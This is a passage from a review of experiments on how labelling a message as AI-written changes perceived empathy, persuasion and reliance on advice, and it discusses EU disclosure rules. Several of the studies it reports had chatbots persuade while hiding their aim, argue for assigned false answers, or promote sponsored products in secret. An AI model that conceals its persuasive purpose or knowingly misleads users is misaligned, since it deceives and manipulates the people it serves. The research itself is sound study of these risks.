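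When Wenger and colleagues asked participants how much effort the responder had made, participants in all four studies rated the AI's effort higher than the humans', by 0.2 to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Perceived effort did seem to matter. In the second study, each extra point of it went with an increase in feeling heard of 1.09 points for human replies and 0.72 for AI replies. But participants may have judged effort largely by the length and care of the text, answered as though the AI were a person, or given higher effort ratings to any reply they liked.

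This counts against the simple claim that people think less of AI empathy because they see it as effortless, but it doesn't fully refute it. The AI's text looked more laborious and carried an AI label, so the label could have reduced perceived effort while the text increased it by more. A crossed experiment that asked the same question would settle this. Researchers could also keep a human label and tell some participants that the writer spent twenty minutes on the reply and others that the writer spent thirty seconds.

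A second explanation is that people doubt an AI's sympathy is sincere. Bing told the participant with the injured partner "I'm so sorry". Those words are evidence of sympathy when a person says them, even though people sometimes say them out of politeness, but not when they come from a program that feels nothing. The accuracy of a summary of the problem doesn't depend on who wrote it. This explanation therefore predicts that an AI label will reduce perceived sharing and care more than perceived understanding, which is close to what Yin, Rubin and Zhao each found.

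Research on messages between people supports the same idea. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) had participants read messages of apology or blame, with or without a label saying that an AI had helped. Participants estimated how likely a warm or a cold person was to send each message. They treated the labelled messages as less informative about the sender's moral character. A reader who thinks an AI drafted an apology has less reason to conclude that the sender is sorry.

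If the label weakens a message by making it seem insincere, the penalty should last as long as people believe that AIs have no feelings, even if they use AI often. It should be smaller for people who think an AI can feel. In Yin and colleagues' data, the label's effect on connection varied with how far participants thought Bing could have experiences such as pain and joy (p = 0.005). But it also varied with how far they thought Bing could plan and reason (p = 0.002), so the effect may depend on a general impression that Bing has a mind.

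The effort and sincerity explanations are hard to tell apart, because a person who cares usually also makes an effort. An experiment could separate them by keeping the text the same and describing the writer either as a tired helpline worker who worked hard on the reply without feeling much, or as a friend who was moved but wrote it quickly. The effort explanation predicts that the reply will feel more supportive when it is attributed to the worker, while the sincerity explanation predicts the opposite. The finding that AI help weakens a human message fits both explanations, since a writer who uses an AI saves effort and may also be expressing feelings that aren't their own.

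A third explanation is that people expect little of AI, or dislike it, and so rate a message lower when it is labelled AI. The penalty would then fade as people used better models. This is consistent with the link with attitudes to Bing, and with Shi and colleagues' finding that an AI seemed more supportive in conversation than people had predicted. Participants in Yin and colleagues' study also felt uneasy on learning that an empathic reply came from an AI, according to a news release about the study (USC, 2024). This unease might wear off as such replies become ordinary.

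Low expectations alone do not explain why participants doubted mainly Bing's concern. Somebody who thought Bing incompetent should have doubted its grasp of the problem at least as much. There is also no clear sign yet that the penalty is fading. Zhao's replication from late 2025 produced a slightly larger estimate than the original study, but its participants were much older (a median age of 46.5, against an average of 28.4), so comparing the two does not cleanly show change over time. It seems most likely that doubt about the AI's sincerity, or something close to it, accounts for much of the penalty, and that a general dislike of AI adds to it in some people. If so, the penalty would shrink with familiarity but not disappear.

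The gap between the labels could also close because people start to value human messages less. Anat Perry, who worked on the study by Rubin and colleagues, told Workplace Insight that "the more we rely on AI, the more our words risk feeling hollow". If people assume that everyone drafts condolences with a chatbot, they will no longer take a human label as evidence that a human chose the words. An experimenter would then measure a smaller label effect and might wrongly conclude that people now accept empathy from machines.

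### Feeling supported and being helped

All of these experiments measured how people felt or what they thought of a reply soon after reading it, which may not match how much the reply helped them. As *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* points out, some people distrust psychologists and avoid therapy that would help them, but their distrust doesn't make the therapy worthless. An AI label might likewise make a message less welcome without making it less helpful.

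USC reports that participants felt more hope and less distress after receiving Bing's words than after receiving a human's, while Rubin and colleagues found that people felt better when the label said human. Both the words and the label can therefore affect a person's mood, at least for a few minutes. The benefit of an active conversation may depend less on the label, since Ho, Hancock and Miner found about the same benefit under both labels in a small study where a hidden human wrote the replies.

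Feeling heard is also different from getting help. The human responders in the experiment with Bing gave more practical advice, and Yin and colleagues think this may have made people feel less heard. Yet the participant with the broken truck might have gained more from a good suggestion than from sympathy. The researchers did not check whether anyone solved their problem, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of reply was better for them.

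Desmond Ong, the review's first author, told the Association for Psychological Science that validating language can do harm in the wrong context, for example when someone is considering suicide. He also worries about "emotional offloading", in which people who turn to an AI with every difficulty never learn to cope by themselves. This could happen even if the AI's replies received the highest ratings for empathy.

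Ong also describes empathy between people as a way of building relationships, so that someone who listens today may be there to help next month. A single reply can't show this, and participants knew that the strangers on Prolific couldn't offer it. Comparing a stranger's message with an AI's therefore leaves out most of what makes a friend's sympathy valuable. To measure benefit, researchers would need to give people support under different labels over a longer period, then record whether they sleep better, resolve a quarrel or ring a friend.

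## Does knowing that the speaker is an AI make people harder to persuade?

Readers find a sympathetic message less sympathetic when it is labeled as coming from an AI, but a speaker they think less of can still change their minds. The label could plausibly make people harder or easier to persuade. People who distrust machines may discount a machine's arguments. Others may see an AI as less partisan than a human campaigner, or find it easier to admit to an AI that they were wrong.

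### One policy message, three labels

For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a message in favor of each of four policies, on geoengineering, drug imports, pay for college athletes and the legal liability of social media platforms. The messages relied on evidence and expert endorsement, and the team corrected factual errors by hand. They chose little-discussed issues because people with weak opinions are easier to persuade, which leaves a larger effect for a label to reduce. Participants rated their support from 0 to 100 before and after reading one message, and average support rose by 9.74 points.

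Most readers believed the labels, so this experiment tests the effect of believing a message came from an AI, not just the effect of the label. The AI and human labels did not differ significantly in how much readers changed their views. Readers who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than those who saw no label (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96). Gallegos and colleagues argue that the comparison with no label is the better guide to the effect of a labelling law, since human-written messages would normally carry no label. The labels also made no significant difference to how accurate readers thought the message was or whether they would share it.

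Older readers may be an exception. Among them, the AI label reduced persuasion by 3.13 points compared with the human label (p = 0.044 after correction for multiple tests). The team examined five characteristics and found such a result only for age, so the finding needs replication.

The labels may also have affected these messages less than they would affect most others. A reader can weigh evidence about drug prices without trusting whoever collected it, which is harder with a personal story. Both labels also described the source as an expert, so an AI label that didn't mention expertise might have reduced the message's persuasiveness more.

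### A live debate about one's own beliefs

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) used conversations instead of fixed text. They asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed or, failing that, another belief that most experts reject. GPT-4o then argued against it for two rounds, using facts chosen for that person's version of the belief. The experimenters told some participants that they were talking to an AI tool and others that they were talking to an "expert". They also independently varied the model's tone, having it write either neutrally or like a person chatting. Tone matters here because participants might not have believed that stiff, machine-like prose came from a human.

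In the final sample of 955 people, confidence in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points out of 100, and confidence in the other beliefs by 5. Neither the label nor the tone made a significant difference, alone or in combination (all p > 0.25).

Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor, which compares how well two models predict the data. It favored a model without label or tone by about 518,000 to 1 over a model with six extra terms, covering label, tone and their combinations with each other and with the type of belief. If each term contributed equally to that ratio, the evidence against any one of them would be only about 9 to 1 (9 to the sixth power is roughly 531,000), which is still decent evidence against a label effect.

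The "expert" label was also ambiguous. In their comments at the end, 45% of the people who saw it wrote as though the expert was human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. If everyone who saw the AI label believed it, the two labels produced different beliefs in between 45% and 79% of people. If believing that the speaker was an AI changed persuasion by 6 points, the label would then have changed it by only about 3 to 5 points.

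People who took the expert for a human changed their minds about as much as those who suspected an AI. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a similar result for human advisers in live chats. Participants thought 53% of these advisers were AIs, and persuasion did not differ with this belief. But these beliefs were not randomly assigned, and a persuasive conversation may change whether people think they are talking to an AI.

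Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, did find that people were harder to persuade when they knew they were talking to an AI. They followed much the same procedure with COVID-19 conspiracy theories, recruiting British and American adults with negative attitudes to the vaccine. Participants debated Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for three rounds. Some knew it was an AI, while others thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. Confidence in the theory fell by 7.1 points under the AI label and by 12.9 under the human label, a difference of 5.9 points (95% interval 2.6 to 9.2). The researchers had expected the AI label to help, because losing an argument to a machine should be less embarrassing.

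That estimate leaves out 87 people who doubted they were talking to a human, about a third of those who saw the human label. Ballot and colleagues found that the excluded people resembled the rest in age, education and initial belief, but this doesn't show that the debate changed their beliefs equally. If none of the excluded people changed their minds, the average fall in belief under the human label would be about 8.8 points, and the gap between the labels would shrink to 1.7, which could be chance. If they moved as much as people under the AI label did, the gap would be about 4. The gap would disappear only if the debate had made them 5 points more confident in the conspiracy theory. So the exclusions may have inflated the label effect but probably did not create all of it.

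The two experiments also differed in subject. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about who is speaking when their health is at stake, and that opinions of AI had worsened by the time they ran their study. Their participants rated the supposed AI as less neutral than the supposed human. Experiments by Ji and Zhang, described in the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, give some support to the idea that health is different. An "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this. But the humans in the COVID-19 debates were mostly students or trainees, whom participants may have found especially unthreatening. A label that named a government doctor might have been less persuasive than the AI label.

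### A label on a chatbot that everyone recognizes

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a current model in a setting close to a real campaign. In July 2026, they had 1,500 British adults chat for two to six turns with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra about one of 60 policies. They presented the chat as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. They instructed the model to persuade with facts and evidence, without revealing that persuasion was its goal.

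A third of the participants saw no notice. Another third saw, for at least ten seconds, a card saying that their partner was an AI, and then a banner throughout the chat. The rest saw a longer card that also named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions and explained that it would not admit its purpose. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a notice, 13.1 with the shorter card, and 6.3 with the longer one.

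Since almost everybody recognized the chatbot without help, comparing the first two figures tests a label and not a belief.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's claim that the label made practically no difference rests on an *equivalence test*. An ordinary test checks whether the data would be surprising if the true effect were zero. If not, researchers report "no significant difference", but this can happen either because the effect is tiny or because the study is too small to detect it. If this experiment had included only 30 people per group, the standard error of the difference would have been about 5 points, judging by how much attitudes varied in the real one. A label that halved persuasion would then have failed to produce a significant result almost three times in four.

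An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that there is no meaningful effect. Before collecting data, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose bounds of 3.7 points in either direction. They then tested whether the data contradicted both a reduction of at least 3.7 points and an increase of at least 3.7 points. After adjusting for initial attitudes, they estimated the label's effect at 0.06 points, with a standard error of 1.23. The distances to the two bounds, in standard errors, are

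(0.06 + 3.7) / 1.23 ≈ 3.1 and (3.7 − 0.06) / 1.23 ≈ 3.0.

The two tests reject effects below −3.7 and above 3.7 (p = 0.002 for the nearer bound). Equivalently, the 90% interval, from −1.97 to 2.08, lies entirely within those bounds. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error at one end.

"Equivalent" means only that the label's effect is smaller than the bounds, which were fairly generous. A label that removed a quarter of the chatbot's 12.6-point effect would have fallen within them. The data were more precise than that, however, and make a reduction of more than about 2 points, or a sixth of the chatbot's effect, unlikely. Gallegos and colleagues used ordinary significance tests. Their confidence interval for the AI label compared with the human label includes a reduction of 2.89 points, or 30% of the average persuasion in their study, so their finding of "no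 significant difference" does not rule out an effect that would matter in a close election.

### Why it helped to reveal the chatbot's purpose

*Intent disclosure* means telling people what an AI has been instructed to achieve. It reduced persuasion by 6.8 points (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3) compared with the AI label alone. Only 79% of the people who saw the disclosure remembered it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that it reduced persuasion by about 8.6 points among those who did.

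They explain this with the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994. It holds that people learn over their lives how advertisers, salespeople and politicians try to influence them. When they recognize an attempt, they use that knowledge to resist, for example by looking for what the speaker has left out. The word "AI" does not prompt that recognition, because people use chatbots to fix spreadsheets and plan holidays, and a machine has no obvious stake in tax policy. Knowing that the speaker was instructed to change their opinion on tax policy gives readers a much clearer warning.

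Participants who saw the intent disclosure were more aware that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale, while the AI label alone did not increase this awareness. They also reported arguing back more in their heads, and 15.5% of them wrote a phrase such as "I disagree" or "not convinced" in their messages, compared with 7.5% of those who saw only the AI label. Those who saw the disclosure were hardly angrier, so they seem to have resisted by thinking harder rather than taking offence.

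The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Participants answered the questions about arguing back after giving their final opinion, so someone who was unconvinced for another reason might also remember having objected. Participants also learned from the card that the chatbot had been instructed to conceal its aim, which could make them distrust its facts even if they already knew it was meant to persuade them.

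Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a warning can make people harder to persuade without mentioning any particular chatbot's instructions. Their warning told American participants that language models can sound confident while being wrong, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present one side of an issue. In one experiment, 1,992 people then discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In another, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, and some also learned which side the model was instructed to argue.

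Across both experiments, the warnings reduced attitude change by 48% (95% interval 37% to 59%) when Orchinik and Rand averaged the percentage reductions. When they combined the results in points instead, the reduction was 2.06 points, about a quarter of the 8.42 points that attitudes moved on average without a warning. Some of the movement without a warning was probably not persuasion. The model usually argued against people's initial answer, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time anyway. A warning can't reduce that part, so percentages of the total understate its effect on persuasion.

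Orchinik and Rand found no significant difference between a general warning, which reduced attitude change by 3.23 points, and one that also gave the model's motive, which reduced it by 3.50. The reported test implies an uncertainty of about three points either way, so the extra information might still have a useful effect. The result suggests that reminding people an AI may have a motive can make them harder to persuade, even if they aren't told what the motive is.

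The warning had no significant effect on people's trust in generative AI as a whole, but other warnings do reduce trust. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT corrected economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Telling people that the model was biased against their party reduced the effect of the correction by 28% and lowered their trust in AI chatbots. The people who were warned also wrote more and argued more, like the participants who saw the intent disclosure. But this chatbot was defending the consensus among economists, so they kept more of their mistaken beliefs.

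Disclosing a chatbot's purpose also doesn't always make people harder to persuade. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had people choose an e-book with the help of a chatbot that promoted a random fifth of the catalogue. When the promotion was secret, people chose a promoted book 61.2% of the time. When they were warned about it and the promoted books were marked "Sponsored", they chose one 55.5% of the time. The difference was not significant, and the reported errors imply a 95% interval from a reduction of 12.5 points to an increase of about 1. Since chance alone would give 20%, even a 12.5-point reduction would remove only about 30% of the chatbot's influence.

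Perhaps shoppers had little reason to resist, because a sponsored novel may be as enjoyable as any other, whereas accepting a political argument means giving up an opinion. Prior knowledge of the promotion is a less likely explanation, since fewer than a quarter of those without the warning reported noticing any bias. Warnings can also change what people think of an AI without changing how much it influences them, as *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* found with flattery.

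### The sales calls

An older field experiment seems to contradict the finding that an AI label makes little difference. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive a sales call from a human or a voice chatbot. When the chatbot did not disclose that it was a machine, it sold as much as proficient human staff and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosing this at the start of the call reduced purchases by 79.7%.

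Such a statement, which tells people they are dealing with an AI, is called an *identity disclosure*. It probably changed many more people's beliefs about whether they were dealing with an AI than the label in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study did, because people who answer the phone and hear a competent salesperson have little reason to suspect a machine. But belief can't be the whole explanation, because the labels on the policy messages also changed most readers' beliefs and had little effect on their opinions.

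A label may also mainly affect whether people stay in a conversation, and have less effect on how much the conversation persuades those who stay. Customers can hang up, whereas participants in an experiment are paid to continue. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required everyone to chat for at least two rounds, and of the 1,025 people who reached one of their cards, only 15 quit before the chat began. They acknowledge that a real campaign's audience could ignore it.

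*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) reports a second field experiment, in which a voice chatbot called 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform to offer them work. Announcing at the start that the caller was a chatbot reduced the probability that a driver responded by about 11%. Filler words and interjections made drivers more likely to respond and to show interest in an order, and they improved the chatbot's performance even when it had disclosed what it was.

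But an 11% loss of listeners is far too small to explain the sales calls. The share of customers who buy is the share who stay multiplied by the share of those who buy after staying:

P(buy) = P(stay) × P(buy | stay).

Purchases fell to 20.3% of their former level. If the share of customers who stayed fell to 89%, as the truck drivers' response rate did, then the purchase rate among those who stayed fell to 0.203 / 0.89, or about 23% of its former level. Customers who stay after such an announcement probably mind machines least, so the effect on an average customer could be even larger.

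Luo and colleagues report that their result held up after checks for non-response and hang-ups, which also counts against the idea that customers simply left. Calls became shorter, but customers who knew they were talking to a machine were also curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Disclosing the chatbot's identity later reduced the loss. Someone who refuses on principle to buy from a machine should be just as likely to refuse after finding out late, as long as they have not yet decided whether to buy. The timing result therefore suggests that early disclosure changed how customers listened to the pitch.

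The laboratory studies also don't support the explanation that AI labels reduce persuasion by making people leave. In the experiment by Boissin and colleagues, more people dropped out when they expected a human expert (47.5%) than when they expected an AI (42.7%). The COVID-19 debates showed a label effect among people who had completed all three rounds. Intent disclosure worked on people who stayed, and they wrote slightly more messages than those who saw no notice. Labels can therefore affect both whether people stay and how much a conversation persuades them, and in the sales calls the second effect seems to have been much larger.

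A better explanation may be that the AI label matters more when listeners have to rely on the speaker. Customers who buy a financial product over the phone can't check most of what they hear, so they have to judge whether the caller understands the product and their needs, whereas readers of a policy message can judge the argument itself. This would explain why the label mattered so much for sales and so little for policy. People who distrust official health advice may likewise judge the speaker first. Nobody has tested this directly. Researchers could do so in live calls that people are free to leave, using the same chatbot throughout and varying both the label and whether listeners can check its claims.

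The estimate of the effect's size may also be out of date. In 2019, customers who had more experience with AI reacted less negatively, and far more people have such experience now.

### What a law on AI labels can achieve

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. *EU announces new rules on AI transparency* (Dent, 2026) reported the next day that the rules were enforceable across the bloc. Companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that those people are told, by the start of the interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. A company therefore can't protect its sales by disclosing late. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes an exception when it is already obvious that the system is an AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026)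 explain how to apply these duties. According to another law firm, William Fry, the Commission's guidance interprets the exception narrowly and covers bots on social networks and voice assistants as well as chatbots.

Other parts of Article 50 concern content. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* lists duties to mark AI-generated material so that machines can detect it, and to disclose deepfakes and AI-generated publications on matters of public interest.

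The rules are meant to reduce the risk of both deception and manipulation, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026). The evidence is more encouraging for deception than for manipulation. When people would otherwise take an AI for a person, as on the phone, a notice can correct that belief and let them decide whether to continue. This is useful even if it changes nobody's opinion. The sales experiment also shows why a voluntary rule would probably fail, since a company that disclosed its chatbot could lose most of its sales to one that did not.

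Disclosing that the speaker is an AI does much less to prevent manipulation. It has almost no effect on persuasion when people already recognize the chatbot as an AI, and because the exception is narrow, many notices will appear on such chatbots. Where a notice changes what people believe about the speaker, its effect on persuasion ranges from no detectable effect for policy messages to a moderate reduction in one study of health beliefs and a very large one in sales. A campaign with good evidence, or with fabricated evidence that looks good, can comply with the identity rule and still persuade.

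Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore propose adding intent disclosure. They suggest modeling it on the EU's separate regulation on political advertising, which requires advertisements to name their sponsor and, where they target people using personal data, to explain how. Their experiment tested aim, method and concealment only as a bundle, so it can't show which part a law should require. The rule would also depend on what the company chooses to report, and a campaign has reason to be vague, since participants who saw the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. Regulators would need the power to inspect the real instructions.

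A general warning like Orchinik and Rand's avoids this problem, because a school or public agency can give it without knowing what any particular chatbot has been told to do. But people may stop noticing a warning they see every day, and no study here measured the effect of repeated warnings. Researchers also need to test whether a general warning makes people reject accurate information along with propaganda, as the warning about political bias did.

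## Does the AI label change how far people rely on advice?

Policy questions often have no right answer, so experimenters who measure persuasion usually can't tell whether a participant should have changed their mind. But advice about a medicine or a probability can be plainly wrong, and following advice more than its accuracy warrants is called *overreliance*. An AI label that makes people follow advice less may help or harm them, depending on how good the advice is.

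### How researchers measure reliance

In many experiments, a participant gets advice but makes the final decision, a setup that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls a judge-advisor system. When the experimenter knows the right answer, each decision falls into one of four types, which *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) names as follows.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
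|---|---|---|
| **Participant follows it** | correct adherence | detrimental adherence (overreliance) |
| **Participant rejects it** | detrimental override (under-reliance) | corrective override |

Counting how often people follow advice is not enough, because the total mixes the two cells in the top row. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that the advice is right in a share *a* of cases, and that anyone who rejects it picks the other answer. Then

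accuracy = a × P(follow | right) + (1 − a) × [1 − P(follow | wrong)].

If a label makes people 10 percentage points more likely to follow advice, whether or not it is right, their accuracy changes by 0.1a − 0.1(1 − a), or 0.1(2a − 1), where a is the share of advice that is right. They gain 6 points if the AI is right 80% of the time and lose 4 if it is right 30% of the time. An experiment therefore has to include wrong advice to measure overreliance. It also needs right advice, because someone who ignored all advice would score perfectly if all of it were wrong.

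A participant may also agree with the advice without being influenced by it. To exclude such cases, researchers ask for an answer before the advice and count only the people who switch. For numerical estimates they can calculate the *weight of advice*:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If someone first guesses that a jar holds 200 sweets, hears a suggestion of 300 and settles on 250, they have given the advice a weight of 0.5.

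Experiments that force people to choose an answer miss another kind of overreliance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which participants could decline to answer. Access to AI advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" responses, even though the advice was usually wrong. It also made people more confident and more often mistaken. Paying participants for accuracy made them somewhat more willing to decline, but still far less willing than people without the AI.

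Stated trust is a poor substitute for measuring how far people rely on advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT or another participant, and others received no advice. Participants were told truthfully whether their adviser was an AI or a human. They rated the AI as more trustworthy than the human adviser by 0.92 standard deviations and its advice as more convincing by 0.91, both large differences. But average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 without advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

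Among advisers who named a sum, the AI suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90, so people who trusted one more than the other had little reason to donate a different amount. The experiment can't separate the effect of the AI label from the effect of what the advisers said, and there is no correct amount to donate. It does show that people can trust one kind of adviser much more than another and still behave much the same.

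### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two well-known findings about advice from machines, both from well before chatbots became common, seem to contradict each other. In *Algorithm aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let people choose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. People who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, chose it less often, even when they had seen it outperform the human. In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore gave people numerical advice and varied only whether it was attributed to an algorithm or to other people. Participants gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm.

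Only the second of these is a label swap. Dietvorst and colleagues varied whether people had seen the algorithm perform. This may explain much of the apparent conflict, because people may start with high expectations of a machine and lose faith in it once they see it err. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, a survey of this literature, notes that giving people even slight control over an imperfect algorithm makes them less averse to it. According to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), experts in a field are often more averse than laypeople.

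*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis, offers a broader way to reconcile the findings. Jackson Lu, a co-author, said in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. On average, people favored AI by 0.27 standard deviations in contexts that met both conditions and favored humans by 0.50 in the rest. This would explain why people might take an algorithm's estimate of a stranger's weight but want a doctor to interpret their own symptoms.

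The rule is less reliable for predicting a single experiment. One version of the analysis in the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* leaves out eight outliers and predicts that about 80% of new studies meeting both conditions would find an effect between −0.14 and 0.67, so some would still find a mild preference for humans. The pooled studies also mix attitudes with behavior. All date from 2022 or earlier, so they provide little evidence about the chatbots that hundreds of millions of people now use. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 effects from 76,142 consumers and found a smaller average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. They describe resistance to AI as rapidly changing and often an artifact of how researchers study it.

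### The same medical advice under three labels

Medical advice seems to call for personal treatment, so the rule predicts aversion to advice from an AI. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, the study in which an AI label lowered a reply's empathy ratings, also measured whether people said they would follow the advice. Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde showed participants short exchanges about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. They attributed the replies to a doctor, an AI chatbot, or a chatbot whose text a doctor had revised. ChatGPT had drafted every reply and a doctor had edited and checked it, so the third label was the closest to the truth.

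In the second of their two experiments, 1,230 British adults were less willing to follow the advice under either AI label than under the doctor label, by at least 0.31 standard deviations. They also thought it less reliable, though no harder to understand. A doctor's supervision did not remove these differences. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* reports a similar result among 1,276 people asked about booking an appointment. On a five-point scale, willingness fell from 3.61 to 3.15 if the doctor used AI to choose treatments, and to 3.32 if the doctor used it only for administration.

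Participants in the study by Reis and colleagues didn't have to follow any advice, however. They imagined being the patient who had asked the question and rated how willing they would be to follow the reply. The only action they could take was to save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the replies. They didn't know the link was fictitious. Of those who saw the doctor label, 19.3% saved it, compared with 18.5% for the AI label and 22.9% for the label naming both. None of these differences was significant, though the experiment could have missed a drop of about 6 percentage points under the AI label. Saving a link also shows curiosity about a service more than willingness to follow its advice.

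The penalty was smaller in a later American experiment. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) attributed advice about cholesterol and chest pain to a human nurse, a specialized "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. The 1,502 participants rated on a four-point scale whether the patient should follow the advice, averaging 3.36 for the human, 3.20 for the AI nurse and 3.22 for ChatGPT. Ratings depended more on whether the advice fitted common sense, averaging 3.40 when it did and 3.12 when it didn't. Landrum and colleagues removed everyone who misidentified the source and deleted their data, so nobody can check whether this distorted the comparison.

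The advice in both of these studies was medically sound, so if the label changed anything by making people less willing to follow it, it caused under-reliance. The same reluctance might protect a patient when an AI gives dangerous advice, but neither study tested that. The label could also be useful if it made people check advice more carefully. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* compared responses to AI and human advice in two experiments and found that people took longer to respond to the AI's advice. A model of their decisions suggested that they wanted more evidence before accepting or rejecting it. They agreed with the AI less often on difficult cases, but only in the second experiment.

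People may also be most reluctant to use an AI's advice before they have seen it. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, used dilemmas that readers had sent to the ethics column of the *New York Times*. One group was asked whom they would rather consult, and chose a human expert over an AI 72.6% of the time. A second group read the columnist's advice and GPT-4's, both truthfully labelled, and found the columnist's more useful 53.2% of the time. A third group read the advice without labels and found the columnist's more useful 46.3% of the time.

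The drop from 72.6% to 53.2% is partly due to a change of question, because choosing an adviser is different from judging two finished texts. Comparing the last two groups isolates the effect of the labels, which was about 7 percentage points. A label might therefore reduce reliance mainly by discouraging people from asking an AI, and have much less effect on those who have read its answer.

The effect of a label also depends on what researchers compare it with. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, people rated the quality of AI advice 0.47 standard deviations higher when it was labelled as an expert's than when it had no label. Relabelling the expert's advice made comparatively little difference. An "AI penalty" measured against a doctor or financial adviser may therefore be largely a bonus for the professional title. The penalty might disappear if the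 human label described an anonymous stranger instead.

### When the AI is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured how people responded to bad advice. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, logic, probability and general facts, and got about 49% right, no better than guessing. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer even if it was false. The first four conversations established the adviser's track record. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

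In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after every conversation. On the final question, which they had felt unsure about, 95% switched to the adviser's answer if it had been right four times, 80% if it had been right twice, and 61% if it had always been wrong. About 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were. In the second experiment, 128 other students got no feedback, and the adviser's track record made no difference. The shares who switched were 90%, 88% and 89% for the three advisers.

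The third experiment was a harder test because the adviser always had to talk students out of a right answer. It randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, and the final question was the one each student had answered both correctly and most confidently. Instead of having a conversation, some students saw only a one-line hint giving the adviser's answer. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer.

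| | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Conversation, with feedback** | 67% | 21% |
| **Conversation, no feedback** | 38% | 48% |
| **Hint, with feedback** | 25% | 6% |
| **Hint, no feedback** | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, the adviser that had argued for four false answers did no worse on the final question than the one that had argued for four true ones. The figures were 48% and 38%, but the difference was not significant, so it doesn't show that people prefer bad advisers. Participants had resisted false claims more than true ones in the earlier conversations, but they could not tell the two advisers apart well enough to change their behavior on the final question.

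Feedback taught people to disregard an unreliable adviser, but it also made them more likely to follow a previously reliable one into an error (67%, compared with 38% of those who had no feedback). People had learned how far to trust the adviser without getting better at judging its individual answers. Someone whose AI is nearly always right may have the same problem, since the evidence that justifies their trust also makes them less likely to notice its occasional errors.

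Students' ratings again didn't match their behavior. In the first experiment, they gave the adviser that had always been wrong 2.5 out of 7 when asked whether they would follow its advice in a real situation, though most of them had just followed it. They also couldn't tell whether it had been mistaken or told to mislead them, and rated the two as about equally likely.

These figures probably overstate how easily an AI could mislead people in ordinary life, because participants earned nothing for being right and the questions had little to do with their lives. The instructions did warn them that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically, but this evidently didn't prevent them from being misled.

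### Why people followed the AI more than the human

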